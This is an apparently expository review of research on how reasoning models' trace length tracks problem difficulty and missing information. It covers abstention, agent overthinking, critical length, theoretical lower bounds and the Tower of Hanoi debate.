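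In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model recognises that information is missing and how often it declines to answer. They trained a Qwen3 reasoning model on questions with missing premises, which made it much better at declining. Even then, it recognised the gap in 77.8% of incomplete questions but declined to answer only 63.6% of them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

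Some newer models show a milder version of the effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) reports on seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Their traces for unanswerable questions were at least as long as those for answerable ones and probably longer (with an estimated probability of 85%). For the four models the researchers later retrained, traces averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a difference of about a fifth. The prompt may explain part of the change since 2025, because it warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as possible if it was. The models needed at most about the first quarter of the trace to identify the gap, so they still produced many tokens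 after finding it. The 83 people whose data the researchers analysed took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

The evidence on larger models concerns their answers, not the length of their reasoning. The frontier models that Gu and colleagues tested solved most complete problems but declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified ones.

Training is a plausible explanation, because a model that practises only on solvable problems is never rewarded for stopping when information is missing. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on complete problems alone, and its score on questions with missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Models earn the most credit on this measure for asking for the missing fact and lose points for inventing it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that training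 for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average.

Training can also reverse the effect on length. Tsvilodub and colleagues added a penalty for the share of the trace that comes after the model first identifies the gap:

$$e = \frac{n - k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. After training with this penalty, the models averaged 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and 689 on answerable ones. Questions with missing information used to get longer traces and now got shorter ones, so the extra length was a learned habit and not an unavoidable result of incomplete questions.

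We should be careful about applying these results to code. A word problem with a missing number has no correct numerical answer, but a programmer can often guess correctly what a helper function does from its name. Halim and colleagues' prompt also asked only for code, so the models had little room to ask a question. Weighing assumptions was more reasonable there than in a problem about sprints.

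### Opening the file instead of guessing

A coding agent can look up the missing code, but early reasoning models didn't always do so. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents fixing issues in SWE-bench Verified. A language model scored each run from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own predictions when it could have looked. The researchers call this overthinking, though the reasoning need not be long. High-scoring agents made long plans without acting on them, issued a string of commands without waiting for the results, or ended the task without checking anything. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and agents with higher scores fixed fewer issues.

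The interface mattered too. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.43 without native function calling, a built-in way for a model to use tools. With it, the score fell to 1.05 and the share of issues that o1 fixed rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The issues were just as hard and the same files were available, so the balance between deliberating and looking can't depend on the task alone. More reasoning didn't mean less looking either, since o1 scored slightly higher at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43).

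More recent agents use much of their extra effort to gather information. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs, including some that differed only in the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Raising Claude Opus 4.8 from "low" to "xhigh" effort increased its average number of actions per task from 31.3 to 54.4. About 13 of the 23 extra actions were exploring the project or reading files. The share of runs in which the agent inspected the state of the project after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%.

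Badertdinov and Golubev didn't examine the reasoning traces, so we can't tell whether deliberation grew faster or slower than looking for information. We can't tell from Balepur and colleagues' token counts either, because they combine the reasoning before each action with the action itself. The balance does vary between models. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that thinking made up 46% to 68% of one Gemma reasoning model's output, depending on the workload, and 29% to 41% of a Qwen model's.

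*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models explore more when a task involves more files. It rearranged the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs did. It replaced direct imports with chains through four intermediate layers, renamed the file that needed fixing, put misleading near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. All eight models opened more files, and the average rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The bug and the required behaviour stayed the same, so the rearrangement must have caused the extra exploration. However, the test didn't isolate the effect of missing information, because following the import chains and ruling out the near-copies also added steps.

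The models opened more files after the rearrangement, but the average share of issues they fixed still fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Li and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that, after exploring, the models had become more likely to explore further and less likely to make an edit. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a similar tipping point, which each model usually has, beyond which opening more files is a sign that the model is struggling.

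Li and colleagues also set new tasks in the rearranged projects, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 succeeded at that task 11.1% of the time on its own and 81.9% of the time with a summary of the rearrangement. The summary nearly gives away the solution, but the jump shows that GPT-5 could usually write the code once it knew how the files fitted together.

### Varying complexity and context separately

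An experiment could separate the effects of complexity and missing context by varying them independently. Every function would depend on outside code. Half would be simple, such as one that calls two helper functions in the right order, and half would be complex, such as one that merges two versions of a record under several rules. Each model would write every function twice, once with the relevant outside code in the prompt and once without it. The table shows the results we should expect if only complexity, or only missing context, affects the length of the trace.

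| | Context supplied | Context withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function | Short on either explanation | Complexity: short. Missing context: long, with many assumptions |
| Complex function | Complexity: long. Missing context: short | Long on either explanation |

The explanations predict different results in only two cells of the table, simple functions without context and complex functions with it. CoderEval can't fill the table because its self-contained and dependent functions are different functions, so they may also differ in complexity.

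Supplying context makes the prompt longer, which might lengthen the trace by itself, so the prompts without context should include an equal amount of irrelevant code. Withholding context also makes the model fail more often, so a model that wrote more whenever it was likely to fail would produce long traces without context, just like a model that responded to the missing information. To tell the two apart, one could compare simple functions without context to complex functions with context, choosing sets that the model fails equally often. The traces should be about equally long if the likelihood of failure determines their length, but longer for the simple functions if the missing information does.

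The reasoning actions would also be informative. If models rarely test dependent code because they can't work out the expected output, they should test more often once the definitions are in the prompt, for complex functions as well as simple ones. For agents, "withheld" code would be in a file they have to find, and it would be sensible for them to read more before deliberating further.

Fan and colleagues' results are a rough version of this experiment in mathematics, with school problems as the simple row and competition problems as the complex one. For DeepSeek-R1, removing a premise multiplied the length by 2.6 on school problems and 2.3 on competition problems. Moving from school to competition problems multiplied it by 2.6 when the problems were complete and 2.2 when they weren't. The two effects are about the same size, so neither explanation is enough for this model. For o1, the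 type of problem mattered far more. Moving from school to competition problems multiplied the length by 7.2 for complete problems and 5.0 for incomplete ones, while removing a premise multiplied it by only 2.4 on school problems and 1.7 on competition problems. The two sets of problems differ in topic and wording as well as complexity, so the effect of the missing premise is more trustworthy.

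## Do harder problems get longer reasoning?

When problems contain everything needed to solve them, reasoning models write more on harder ones, on average. Researchers have found this in contest mathematics, visual puzzles and everyday reasoning tasks, using quite different measures of difficulty. The relationship is much weaker for individual problems than for averages. It also seems to depend heavily on how many steps a solution takes, which is only one of the things that make a problem hard.

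### The rise on three benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from Meta. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested models on 820 original problems that need little specialist knowledge, running many of the models at several effort settings. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the models' own scores, using item response theory. Leaving out a correction for lenient or strict graders, their model is:

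$$y_{ij} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$$

$y_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on problem $j$, converted to log-odds, and $\theta_i$ is the model's ability. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model should get half marks, and $a_j$ is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. Patel and colleagues plotted the average number of tokens spent on each problem against $b_j$ and found a roughly exponential rise, with each equal step in difficulty multiplying the tokens by about the same factor.

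I trust the rise more than its shape, because two problems with the same score can have very different estimated difficulties. If a model of ability 0 scores 30% on a problem, the log-odds are about −0.85, so the formula gives a difficulty of 0.85 if $a_j$ is 1 and 4.2 if $a_j$ is 0.2. Many of the problems also have difficulties far above the ability of any model tested, so those estimates are extrapolations.

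The token counts include the prompt, and problems with PDF documents tend to be among the harder ones, so part of the rise could come from longer prompts. This probably isn't the main cause, since only 79 of the 820 problems have a PDF. The newest models in the August 2026 version are GPT 5.4, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the curve doesn't cover models released later in the year.

Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MME-Reasoning*, compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on 1,188 logic questions with images, which they labelled easy, medium or hard. Both kinds of model gave longer responses to harder questions. The increase was as much as 5,000 tokens for o4-mini and 3,000 for Seed1.5-VL, but under 300 for the chat models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. It is less clear whether the reasoning models' increase was also larger in proportion to response length, because GPT-4o's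 responses averaged only 328 tokens.

Language models were already writing more on harder problems before most reasoning models were released. In December 2024, Yue, Madaan and colleagues tested ten models in *HARP* on 4,780 problems from American mathematics contests, sorted into six difficulty levels by expert ratings of the contests. All ten models wrote more at the higher levels, though only two, o1-mini and o1-preview, were reasoning models.

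Solutions written by people got longer with difficulty as well. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the habit from such text. A simpler possibility is that a solution to a harder contest problem has more in it, whoever writes it. Either way, a model can show the rise without any training to reason at length. (A finished solution leaves out the time its author spent stuck, so its length doesn't measure how long people think.)

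Token limits distort the measured rise in reasoning length on HARP in both directions. At the hardest level, 64% of o1-preview's attempts failed to finish, compared with 0.9% at the easiest, almost always because they ran out of tokens. Its true increase must therefore be larger than the measured one. Llama 3.1 70B also failed to finish more often on harder problems, but when ordinary models hit the limit, they were usually repeating themselves or counting upwards endlessly, which inflates the increase. Length also rises with difficulty among just the problems each model solved.

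### Adding one step at a time

Hard contest problems differ from easy ones in topic and wording as well as in the work they require. To limit these other differences, *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 question templates with 30 versions of each. In one template, the task is to update a matrix by a given rule, once in version 1, twice in version 2, and so on up to 30 times in version 30. Within a template, nearly everything except the number of steps stays the same.

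They ran ten models eight times on every version and calculated the rank correlation between the number of steps and the average length of the reasoning. A value of 1 means that every added step came with a longer average trace. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Language | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
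| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-80B-Next | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For most models this is strong evidence that adding steps to a problem lengthens the reasoning. The smallest model has an overall correlation of 0.88, but the length of its traces hardly changed with extra steps in code and tended to decrease with them in the language questions.

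Even the correlations near 1 don't show that the number of steps closely predicts the length of a single trace, because Zhang and colleagues averaged over questions before correlating. Suppose that each step adds 50 tokens to a trace, while other influences make its length vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. Over a range of 1 to 30 steps, the correlation for single traces would be about 0.40. Averaging 40 traces at each number of steps would raise it to about 0.94, although each step would still add only 50 tokens. The coding agent in *SHERLOC* showed the same gap between averages and individual issues.

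Averaging over models causes a different problem, because the wordiest models dominate the average. If one model goes from 10,000 tokens on easy problems to 40,000 on hard ones while four others always write 1,000, the group average rises from 2,800 to 8,800. Patel and colleagues write that essentially every model reasons longer on harder problems, but their plot averages over all the models, and they give no separate figures for each one.

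*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 consistently used the most tokens on a set of puzzles, but GPT-5 was the most accurate and the most token-efficient at every difficulty level. Pooling results from such models mixes a problem's effect on reasoning length with each model's usual length.

A single correlation over a wide range of difficulty can also be misleading, because it can be high even if reasoning length doesn't increase with difficulty within parts of that range. If a model writes 500 tokens on every contest problem from levels 1 to 3 and 5,000 on every problem from levels 4 to 6, and each level has the same number of problems, length and level have a correlation of 0.88. Yet the model writes no more for a level 6 problem than for a level 4 one. For some models, the link between length and difficulty does weaken or reverse on very easy and very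 hard problems.

Rank correlations also ignore how much length changes. If effort were proportional to the work, two unrelated questions asked together should take about as many tokens as the two asked separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 250 pairs of mathematics questions, measuring the total error relative to the expected length:

$$\text{nMAD} = \frac{\sum |C(x_{12}) - (C(x_1) + C(x_2))|}{\sum (C(x_1) + C(x_2))}$$

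$C(x_1)$ and $C(x_2)$ are the average lengths for the separate questions, and $C(x_{12})$ is the average length for the pair. A model would score 0 if the length for each pair equaled the sum of the lengths for its separate questions. The ten models scored between 0.32 and 0.53, so the length for a pair typically differed from that sum by a third to a half. Some of this difference must be ordinary variation between runs, which averaging eight samples doesn't fully remove. But in one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it, which is hard to justify because the second task also includes squaring.

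### A task as a finite automaton

Problems can be hard for reasons other than the number of steps they require. One GIM problem shows a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes didn't exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. Solving the problem takes only one observation, but that observation is hard to make. By contrast, a chess puzzle in MME-Reasoning asks for a single move that gives checkmate, and o4-mini wrote 24,600 tokens on it. Finding that move can require checking many others.

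To separate kinds of complexity more precisely, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, described tasks as deterministic finite automata. An automaton is an imaginary machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the symbol:

$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Their example is parity, the question of whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even" because it hasn't yet read any 1s. A 0 leaves the state alone and a 1 switches it. For the string 00110, it runs as follows:

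| Step | Digit read | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Even |
| 2 | 0 | Even |
| 3 | 1 | Odd |
| 4 | 1 | Even |
| 5 | 0 | Even |

The answer is "even". The run length $N$ is 5 because the machine made five transitions, and the number of states $k$ is 2. A longer string would increase $N$ but not $k$. Finding the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by three would raise $k$ to 3 for the same string.

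Lee and colleagues treated ten tasks this way. In one, footballers swap positions and the model must give one player's final position. $N$ is the number of swaps, and the number of players is a proxy for $k$. The prompts contained only the ordinary question, without the automaton.

The fit is looser for some tasks. When the task is to predict the output of a Python program, $k$ is the size of the program's syntax tree, which is a rough stand-in for a number of states. In a puzzle about who is telling the truth, $N$ and $k$ both equal the number of people, so that task can't separate them.

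### The length at which accuracy peaks

For each task and model, Lee and colleagues generated many versions of the task with different values of $N$ and $k$. They gave no instruction about length, grouped the responses by length, and calculated each group's accuracy. Accuracy tended to rise with length up to a point and then fall. They call the length at which accuracy peaks the critical length, $L^*$. For DeepSeek-R1 on a task that involves tracking a position in a list, $L^*$ ranged from 258 to 1,683 tokens depending on $N$ and $k$.

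They then asked which kind of complexity moves the peak. The average correlation of $L^*$ with run length was 0.80, and with the number of states only 0.23. Models differed a good deal, as the individual correlations show:

| Model | Reasoning model? | $L^*$ and $N$ | $L^*$ and $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Yes | 0.60 | −0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Yes | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.32 |
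| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.67 | 0.25 |

(The listed values for $N$ average 0.78, slightly below the reported 0.80.)

Run length matters for every model, including those not trained to reason at length. The result for the number of states is less certain. DeepSeek-R1-7B alone pulls down the average, which would be 0.34 without it, and Lee and colleagues list its peak lengths for only two of the ten tasks. Still, ten of the eleven models have a stronger correlation with $N$ than with $k$ in absolute terms, usually by a wide margin. This supports Lee and colleagues' interpretation that models use the extra tokens to track a changing state one transition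 at a time.

The peak doesn't prove that reasoning for longer than $L^*$ makes answers worse. Where possible, the researchers had models choose the most probable token each time, so most of the variation in length came from different questions, not repeated attempts at the same one. Questions that happened to be awkward could have produced both longer responses and more errors. In one long DeepSeek-R1 trace, the model recounts a string of brackets, getting 18, 19 and 20 at different points, and then answers wrongly. That trace seems to be long because the model couldn't settle on a count.

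As a practical test, Lee and colleagues used a linear regression to predict $L^*$ for new combinations of $N$ and $k$. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept only those close to the predicted length. Average accuracy rose by 0.0 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 94.3% to 97.0%, but most of its gain came from two tasks, checking brackets (11.6 points) and predicting program output (7.1 points). It gained at most 1.6 points on any other task. Length is therefore only a weak indicator of whether an answer is right, and using it means generating some answers that are thrown away.

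The length at which a model is most accurate, its critical length, is also different from the length it chooses. Suppose a model averages 1,500 tokens on both five-step and twenty-step problems, but is most accurate at 800 tokens on the five-step problems and 1,900 on the twenty-step ones. Its critical length would rise with the number of steps, but its chosen length would not. GIM, MME-Reasoning, HARP and Zhang and colleagues' experiment measure chosen length. Lee and colleagues measure critical length and leave open whether reinforcement learning brings the two closer together.

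### How much reasoning does a problem need?

The fewest tokens a model needs to answer a problem correctly might be far below both its usual length and the length at which it is most accurate. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines difficulty as this minimum. It splits a trace into steps at the line breaks and looks for the shortest opening portion that lets the model answer correctly. Later steps make the trace longer but don't count toward the difficulty. If the model can answer correctly with no reasoning, the problem has a difficulty of zero for that model, even if it would normally write three pages.

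For some tasks, it is possible to prove a lower bound on the length of reasoning required. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified language model that can pass only a limited amount of information forward each time it produces a token. If we split the input in two at any point, the model gets a summary of the first part, limited to a fixed number of bits, and can look back at a fixed number of individual tokens from that part.

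Such a model can in principle determine the parity of a string of any length without reasoning, because one bit is enough to record whether the first part had an even or odd number of 1s. The length of an automaton's run therefore doesn't always match the amount of reasoning a task requires. Real models may still get parity wrong, since the analysis only considers limits on the flow of information.

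Deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s is harder. The first ten digits can contain zero to ten 1s, so there are eleven possible counts, but a three-bit summary has only eight values. At least two counts must share a summary, and we can choose the remaining digits so that 1s are in the majority for one count and not for the other. The proof also arranges the input so that the few digits the model looks up are the same in both cases. The model then has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer and gets one wrong.

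Tomlinson and colleagues extended this argument to every token of a reasoning trace and proved that the number of tokens needed for the majority task must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. They proved the same for finding three numbers that match a condition. For deciding whether a network has a path between two points, they proved that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of connections. In their tests, the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens, and accuracy fell substantially when the researchers set the token budget too low.

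In another task, each entry in a list points to the next entry to look up, and the model has to follow the chain. The required reasoning grows with the length of the chain rather than the length of the list, which can be far longer.

On tasks like these, a model's judgement about difficulty could affect mainly the tokens it uses beyond the minimum. Tomlinson and colleagues found that frontier models often use substantially more tokens than the lower bounds require.

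## Where does the link between length and difficulty break?

Reasoning length tracks difficulty best on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy problems, models write far more than they need to, and on very hard ones, some write less as the problems get harder. The link also weakens when a prompt combines two problems. In a small model trained on one type of maze, the link disappeared on other types.

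### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked early reasoning models for the sum of 2 and 3. These models used an average of 1,953% more tokens than ordinary ones. QwQ-32B-Preview reached the answer within 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total. It solved the problem 13 times, using a story about counting objects, a check by subtraction, and conversions into binary and Roman numerals.

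Responses can contain this waste and still get longer as problems get harder. On MATH500, a set of 500 contest problems, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 both used more tokens on harder problems but went through fewer solutions. (Chen and colleagues count each part of a response that states an answer as one solution.) DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per problem at the two easiest levels and 3.9 at the two hardest, so the extra tokens came from longer solutions rather than more checking. QwQ's solutions averaged about 210 tokens on elementary-school word problems and 750 on MATH500. A model that matched its checking to the risk of error would presumably re-solve hard problems more often, although that would also take more tokens.

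More recent open models have the same habit. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut traces off at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They then found the earliest cut at which accuracy reached its peak and calculated the share of tokens that came after it:

$$\text{OR} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}$$

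The overthinking ratio is the share of a reasoning trace that comes after accuracy first peaks. If accuracy first peaks after 1,000 tokens of a 4,000-token trace, the ratio is 75%. Across six models, it averaged 78.8% on MATH500 and 57.2% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest. For one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the ratio reached 92% on MATH500.

When each estimate rests on 16 answers, chance can create a peak. If true accuracy stayed at 50% over 30 cuts, the best of the 30 estimates would probably be around 75%. The MATH500 figure is less vulnerable to this because models usually solve those problems, which leaves little room for accuracy to rise by chance. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) used a different method and got a lower but still large figure. In five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the model had committed to its final answer.

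Extra reasoning text has little room to improve accuracy on simple questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) includes a set of simple questions on which models that write out no reasoning already score between 81% and 97%.

The strongest current models may waste less reasoning on easy tasks. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on visual CAPTCHAs. Stronger models concentrated their reasoning on the hardest quarter of the tasks, while weaker ones wrote almost as much on the easiest quarter. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, averaged 319 tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and succeeded 32% of the time. However, the tasks were ranked by how often the ten models as a group failed them. A weak model may find the "easy" tasks hard too, so writing almost as much on them isn't necessarily overthinking.

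### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

For hard tasks, the best-known evidence comes from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

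As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more and solved fewer. Near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, they started writing less, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its trace and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it went through wrong solutions first and reached a correct one late. On the largest, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one.

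*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that the test had penalised models for not solving impossible versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain people being left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The second objection was that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. One model had stopped partway through a list, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though this was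 a preliminary test with few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. The main result held, because models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain a short trace, but not the mistakes. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

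Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that the model didn't have to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Its total token use also fell at that point, partly because a run ended at the first mistake. Average token use per request isn't affected by runs ending early in this way, and it also fell once the puzzle was too hard for the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as the model implicitly recognizing that the task was infeasible.

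Another of their experiments casts doubt on that interpretation. When two copies of the model worked on the tower together, they began to struggle at four disks, yet their token use stayed high. They usually made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth endlessly. If the model used fewer tokens whenever it detected a hopeless puzzle, it should have done so here too. The fall in token use seems to depend on how the task is set up as well as on whether the model can solve it.

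The River Crossing results also show that difficulty doesn't always depend on the number of steps. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves without using many tokens. A long crossing with a roomy boat can follow one simple routine, so the solution can be long without being hard to find. Gemini used the most tokens, and had the least success, with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. In most of the tasks in Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, extra steps did require longer reasoning.

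### Problems that nobody has solved

Later models show a milder fall in output on research mathematics. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, March 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems whose answers a computer can check. The researchers have since expanded their results. People had already solved the ten problems at level 0. The rest were open, and the researchers used their own judgement to sort them into three levels, from problems that known techniques could probably solve to potential breakthroughs. The table gives each model's average output, in thousands of tokens, at its highest effort setting.

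| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 12% less output at level 3 than at level 0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 26% less. GPT 5.4 Pro's output peaked at level 1 and then fell by nearly half. Kimi K2.6 instead produced the most at level 3. Successful attempts at level 0 were shorter, so including them understates the decline. Among failed attempts alone, Opus's output fell from 101,700 tokens at level 0 to 73,900 at level 3.

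With one attempt per problem and only ten problems at level 0, a few unusual traces could shift these averages. Apart from GPT 5.4 Pro, the models in the table solved nothing above level 0, so the fall in their averages from level 1 to level 3 follows the experts' opinion of the problems' difficulty rather than the models' failure rate.

For the three open-weight models, Wang and colleagues also used keywords to count strategy changes. GLM 5.1 changed strategy about once every 960 tokens at level 0 and once every 330 at level 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that models abandon each line of reasoning sooner on harder problems, which would be underthinking, or dropping an approach before working on it enough. But Kimi K2.6 also switched more than twice as often at level 3, and its traces got longer, so quick switching doesn't always mean less reasoning overall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026)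 cites a similar earlier result from a different group, Wang et al. (2025), who found that wrong responses across several hard benchmarks had 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more switches between thoughts.

Stopping early is sensible when further work is unlikely to change the result. Suppose 20,000 more tokens would raise the chance of success from 30% to 45% on one problem and from 0.1% to 0.2% on another. Stopping would forgo 15 percentage points on the first and 0.1 on the second. By this standard, writing less at level 3 did not visibly hurt Opus's results, since the longer traces at levels 1 and 2 all failed too. The level 3 traces still averaged 73,900 tokens, which is too long to count as giving up.

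Some traces look less sensible. DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several combinations of functions while working on the volume of a knot, wrote "I'm going to fail", and submitted a formula it called a guess. It also hinted at time pressure in this and other traces, although the prompt set no time limit. If the model stops early because of an imaginary deadline, its reason for stopping has nothing to do with the problem.

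A better test would be to make models continue past the point where they stop and measure how often they succeed. If they almost never succeed, stopping was sensible. A stronger model can solve some of these problems, since GPT 5.6 Sol Max solved three level 2 problems that GPT 5.4 Pro had failed to solve.

### Two questions in one prompt

Sensible or not, a fall in effort on harder problems violates the "laws of reasoning" that Zhang and colleagues propose. Their laws describe how an ideal reasoning model's effort and accuracy should change with the complexity of a question $x$:

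$$C(x) = \alpha\,\kappa(x) + o(\kappa(x)) \qquad\qquad A(x) = e^{-\lambda\,\kappa(x)}$$

Complexity, $\kappa(x)$, is the smallest number of elementary steps in a valid solution. $C(x)$ is the average length of the reasoning, $\alpha$ is the number of tokens per step, and $o(\kappa(x))$ is overhead that becomes negligible on long problems. $A(x)$ is accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets how fast it declines as complexity grows. The formula for accuracy assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that one mistake makes the answer wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, accuracy is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

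Researchers can rarely calculate $\kappa$, so Zhang and colleagues test what the laws imply. A question with more steps should never get less reasoning, and most models they tested came close to that on average. When one prompt contains two unrelated questions, their token counts should add and their chances of success should multiply, so accuracies of 80% and 70% should give a 56% chance of getting both right.

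Here is an invented example of how a model can break the rule about tokens:

| Pair | Tokens when asked separately | Expected together | Actual together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 + 1,000 | 1,400 | 900 | 500 |
| B | 600 + 600 | 1,200 | 1,700 | 500 |

The differences add up to 1,000 tokens and the expected lengths to 2,600, so the relative error is 0.38, which is typical of the ten models in the study. The actual lengths also add up to 2,600, so this model's average length on combined questions is exactly as expected, even though its length on each pair is off by 500 tokens.

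DeepSeek-R1 reasoned longer when it only had to square a number than when it had to work out a sum first, and its accuracy on the squaring alone was 12.5 percentage points lower. If the example used eight attempts per question, as the main experiment did, that difference is a single answer. Two models specially trained to control their reasoning length had errors of 0.33 and 0.34, slightly worse than the 0.32 of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which had no such training.

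A model can break the law for good reasons. If it spends 300 tokens restating any prompt and laying out its answer, asking two questions together saves 300 tokens, which is a fifth of the total if the questions take a combined 1,500 tokens when asked separately. The law leaves out this overhead because it hardly matters on long problems, but many contest problems are short. Following the law can also be a poor policy, since the model would never stop early on a hopeless problem.

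Zhang and colleagues also trained four models to follow the rule more closely. For each pair of questions, a larger model wrote eight traces for each question and eight for the combination. From the traces with correct answers, the researchers kept one for each question and one for the combination, choosing the three where the length of the combination's trace was closest to the sum of the other two. After training on these traces, the smallest model's error fell from 0.53 to 0.31, and its rank correlation between steps and length on code questions rose from 0.15 to 0.91.

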